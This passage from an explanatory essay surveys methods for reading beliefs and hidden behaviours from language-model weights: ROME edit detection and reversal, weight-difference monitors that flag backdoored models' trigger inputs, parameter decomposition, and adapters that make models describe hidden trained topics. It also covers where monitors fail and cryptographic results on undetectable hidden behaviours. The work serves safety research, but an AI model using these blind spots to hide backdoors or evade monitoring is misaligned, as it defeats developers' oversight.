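The researchers made 600 edits with known answers and put each edited matrix into the model in turn, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained other weights in one layer until the model gave the right answer for each matrix, then tested it on matrices from edits not used in this training. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer for ROME edits. A relation here is a type of fact, such as who leads a country.

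| Model | Relations used in training | Other relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

This is close to reading a belief from weights alone, because the inspector doesn't have to ask about the fact. She still has to run an adapted copy of the model, though only on five meaningless tokens. She also recovers only part of the belief, since she can't tell from "Rome" what the model now places there. Youssef and colleagues think the method works mainly because the edit makes the new answer far too probable. A fact learned in ordinary training probably wouldn't stand out so much.

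They also found a way to undo edits that requires no training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition lists from largest to smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a piece, and each uvᵀ is a matrix built from two vectors of length 1. An edit that adds a large rank-one correction should show up among the first few pieces. In GPT2-XL, the first piece was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and the edit seemed to span several pieces.

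Deleting the first 11 pieces from GPT2-XL's edited matrix restored the model's original next token in 94.5% of cases. The best results for the other models were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. An inspector could remove a planted belief this way without running the model or learning what the belief was, although Youssef and colleagues had to run the model to show that the method worked. The method removes every edit in the matrix, so *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) looks for ways to reverse some edits and keep others.

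### Studying what training changed

Further training changes many weight matrices, usually without anyone choosing a fact to replace. An inspector who has the original model can apply the same decomposition to the difference between its weights and those of the further-trained model.

The grid agent shows what this can reveal. If we subtract its original formulas for the scores from the ones with the ranking reversed, we get

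change in the score for right = −2 × (a1 + a2)

change in the score for left = 2 × (a1 + a2)

The two agents' weights differ by a rank-one matrix. We can see from this matrix, without running either agent, that the change affects only the response to a1 + a2 and moves the score from one side to the other.

Zhong and Raghunathan apply this idea to language models. In each layer, they decompose the weight difference for two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's main stream of activations, and keep the 20 largest pieces from each matrix. The vector u in each piece is a direction that the altered model writes into its activations more or less strongly than the original does. They use these directions to monitor and steer the model.

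| Step | Does the altered model have to run? |
|---|---|
| Subtract the weights and find the directions | no |
| Learn the normal range of activations along each direction | yes, on ordinary conversations |
| Flag an input that falls outside the range | yes, on that input |
| Describe a direction in words | yes, on many conversations |
| Remove a direction to suppress the behaviour | yes |

The monitor shouldn't raise many false alarms. Suppose it has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and another arrives. If they come in random order, the new one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations this chance would be at most about 0.26%.

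Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests if the prompt contained a trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts with triggers, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only two thirds. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they used other triggers.

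The directions can also reveal knowledge that training has hidden but not removed. As with edited facts, a model's behaviour can then be a poor guide to what its weights contain. After developers trained one model to forget hazardous biology, steering it along these directions recovered about 77% of its original performance on a test of that knowledge.

Working out what a direction represents is harder than finding it. The researchers ran versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama on a million conversations and had another model summarise those with the most extreme values along each direction. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen also used emojis most often, in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

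These labels can describe only what appears in the conversations. If no conversation contains a backdoor's trigger, the inspector may find the right direction without learning what it does. A missing label doesn't rule out a change in behaviour either. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's further training data, yet none of its directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change behaviour. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether there was no change or the method missed it.

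When they tried their method without the original model, by decomposing the altered weights directly, it detected everything in some models and did little better than chance in others. Someone who has only the altered weights can't yet rely on it.

### Splitting weights into working parts

Most beliefs and goals won't come from a late stage of training that an inspector can isolate by subtraction. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to split all of a network's weights into parts that each do one job. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tested it on toy networks, where it found the known mechanisms only when they chose its settings very carefully. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) was meant to fix this problem.

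Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, as in the decomposition above, but choose the parts by what they do instead of by their size. They look for parts with these properties:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
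- The model needs only a few of them for any given input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each part is simple.

The phrase "in any combination" rules out a set of parts that works only as a look-up table. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, plus one more part to make the sum correct. Switching on the right part for each text would match the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works. These parts fail the test because switching on the parts for other texts as well would spoil the output.

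The researchers ended up with about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many had recognisable functions, and the researchers traced how parts work together to choose between "his" and "her" or to close a bracket. They also edited by hand a part that helped complete emoticons, so that the model tended to write "o" after the colon. Ordinary further training on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers stress that they picked an easy case. Still, their understanding of what a weight did let them predict the effect of changing it.

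The decomposition is only approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts it marked as important for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts could also find one that changed the output drastically. The researchers say it is unclear how resistant a good decomposition should be to such searches.

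Although the parts are made of weights, finding them requires running the model on a great deal of text, so rare inputs are still a problem. A second network learns from the activations which parts matter for which input. If some weights matter only for a trigger that never appears in the text, nothing in the procedure favors separating them from the rest. They could end up in the small remainder that the method treats as unimportant by definition. Nobody has yet used the method to isolate anything like a goal.

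### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an altered model to describe how it has changed. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without retraining the rest.

They first made 4,760 altered versions of one model, each with a hidden tendency to bring up a different topic when given its own three-digit trigger. One version worked references to American basketball into its answers if the user's message began with a code starting with 432. Without its trigger, each version answered like a normal assistant.

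The researchers then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. They attached it to each one, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter's weights to make the right answer more likely. The question never included the trigger. They then tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions, whose topics it hadn't seen. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

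On Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76. Without the adapter, the altered model scored 1.21 when asked the same question and 1.38 when asked 20 varied questions. The adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions that included the secret trigger. It also worked on a kind of trigger that wasn't in its training data, an invisible character placed at the start of the message (4.66) or at a random point in it (4.58).

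In a second task, each altered version had learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, such as a report of a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The stories never stated the headline. A new adapter, trained on 8,760 versions, had to make the model produce the headline. It did this nearly as well as the first adapter did its own task, but neither adapter worked on the other's task.

| Model and hidden content | Topic adapter | Headline adapter | Question without an adapter |
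|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, headline | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, topic | 4.82 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Gemma3-4B, headline | 1.08 | 4.56 | 1.00 |

An inspector would therefore have to know roughly what kind of thing the model was hiding before choosing an adapter. Goel and colleagues hope that training on more varied changes and questions will help. They also wonder whether a better adapter could make an ordinary model report which of its behaviours would most worry its developers, but haven't tried this.

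The method needs no trigger, and avoiding the need for one is one of the main reasons to read weights. But it runs the altered model, so it meets the requirement only if harmless runs are allowed. Goel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce. The adapter may only have learned to describe the traces that narrow training leaves in activations. If so, it might miss what a model learns from varied data. A hidden interest in basketball is also more like a habit than a goal that guides plans.

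### What inspection can't find efficiently

Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, but the adapters failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. The researchers suspect that finding a trigger is harder than finding the behaviour it releases, though they call this partly speculation. They compare the problem to reading a short computer program, where it may be obvious from the code that the program can answer "yes" or "no" but very hard to find an input that makes it answer "yes". An inspector might likewise learn how a model can behave without finding what triggers the behaviour.

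Some mathematical results limit what any method could achieve. The best known is that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Chalmers notes that if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether a computation halts, we won't always be able to work out those attitudes.

The theorem matters less for a finite network. A single pass through a transformer always stops after a fixed number of steps. If the length of the input is also limited, there are finitely many inputs, and a computer could in principle check them all. A model that runs indefinitely and keeps notes in an unlimited outside memory is more like a general program, so the theorem is more relevant to it. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and a method could still exist that works for the models people actually build.

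For finite networks, checking every input would take too long, and there is probably no faster method that always works. Any logical formula can be written as a network of similar size, so a fast method for deciding whether some input produces a given output would also decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula. Nobody knows a fast way to do that in general, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

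Cryptographers have proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, someone who controls the training can hide a behaviour so well that no efficient inspection of the weights could distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on common assumptions about which calculations are hard.

These results mean that finding nothing suspicious in a model's weights can't guarantee that it has no hidden behaviour, especially if its developer wanted to conceal it. But they describe the worst case, and don't show that ordinary training hides beliefs or goals in this way. The cryptographic proofs don't cover large language models in general, and an inspector with an untampered copy of the model could at least see that the weights differed.

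### When the answer lies outside the network

Even unlimited computing power might not be enough to tell what a belief is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid people there call "water" is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and her double there could be alike in every internal respect relevant to their thoughts. Yet when each thinks that there is water in the sea, the person on Earth is thinking about H₂O and her double is thinking about XYZ. Philosophers call the view that a thought's content can depend on the thinker's surroundings *externalism*.

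If externalism is right, two networks with identical weights could have different beliefs. Suppose someone builds a second grid agent with the same twelve weights but gives it sensors that detect mould instead of cheese. Its sum a1 + a2 tracks mould, and the agent heads for mould. Studying the weights could not reveal the difference, but examining the sensors or the training history would.

Chalmers offers three replies. The first is to let interpreters use facts about the environment as well as the network, although it may be unclear in advance which facts they need, and some may be unknown. The second is to restrict interpretation to *narrow content*, the part of a belief's content that depends only on what is inside the system. He thinks that all mental states have narrow content and that it may be enough for many purposes. The third is a compromise that uses facts about the environment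 where we have them and descriptions where we don't. For example, we could say that a system has a belief about "the clear liquid around here" rather than about water, usually without losing much of the explanation.

Descriptions like that are often enough to predict what a system will do. Someone who knew only the weights could tell that both grid agents go to whatever sets off their sensors. But a developer would probably want to know whether that was cheese or mould, and she would have to look at what the sensors detect to find out.
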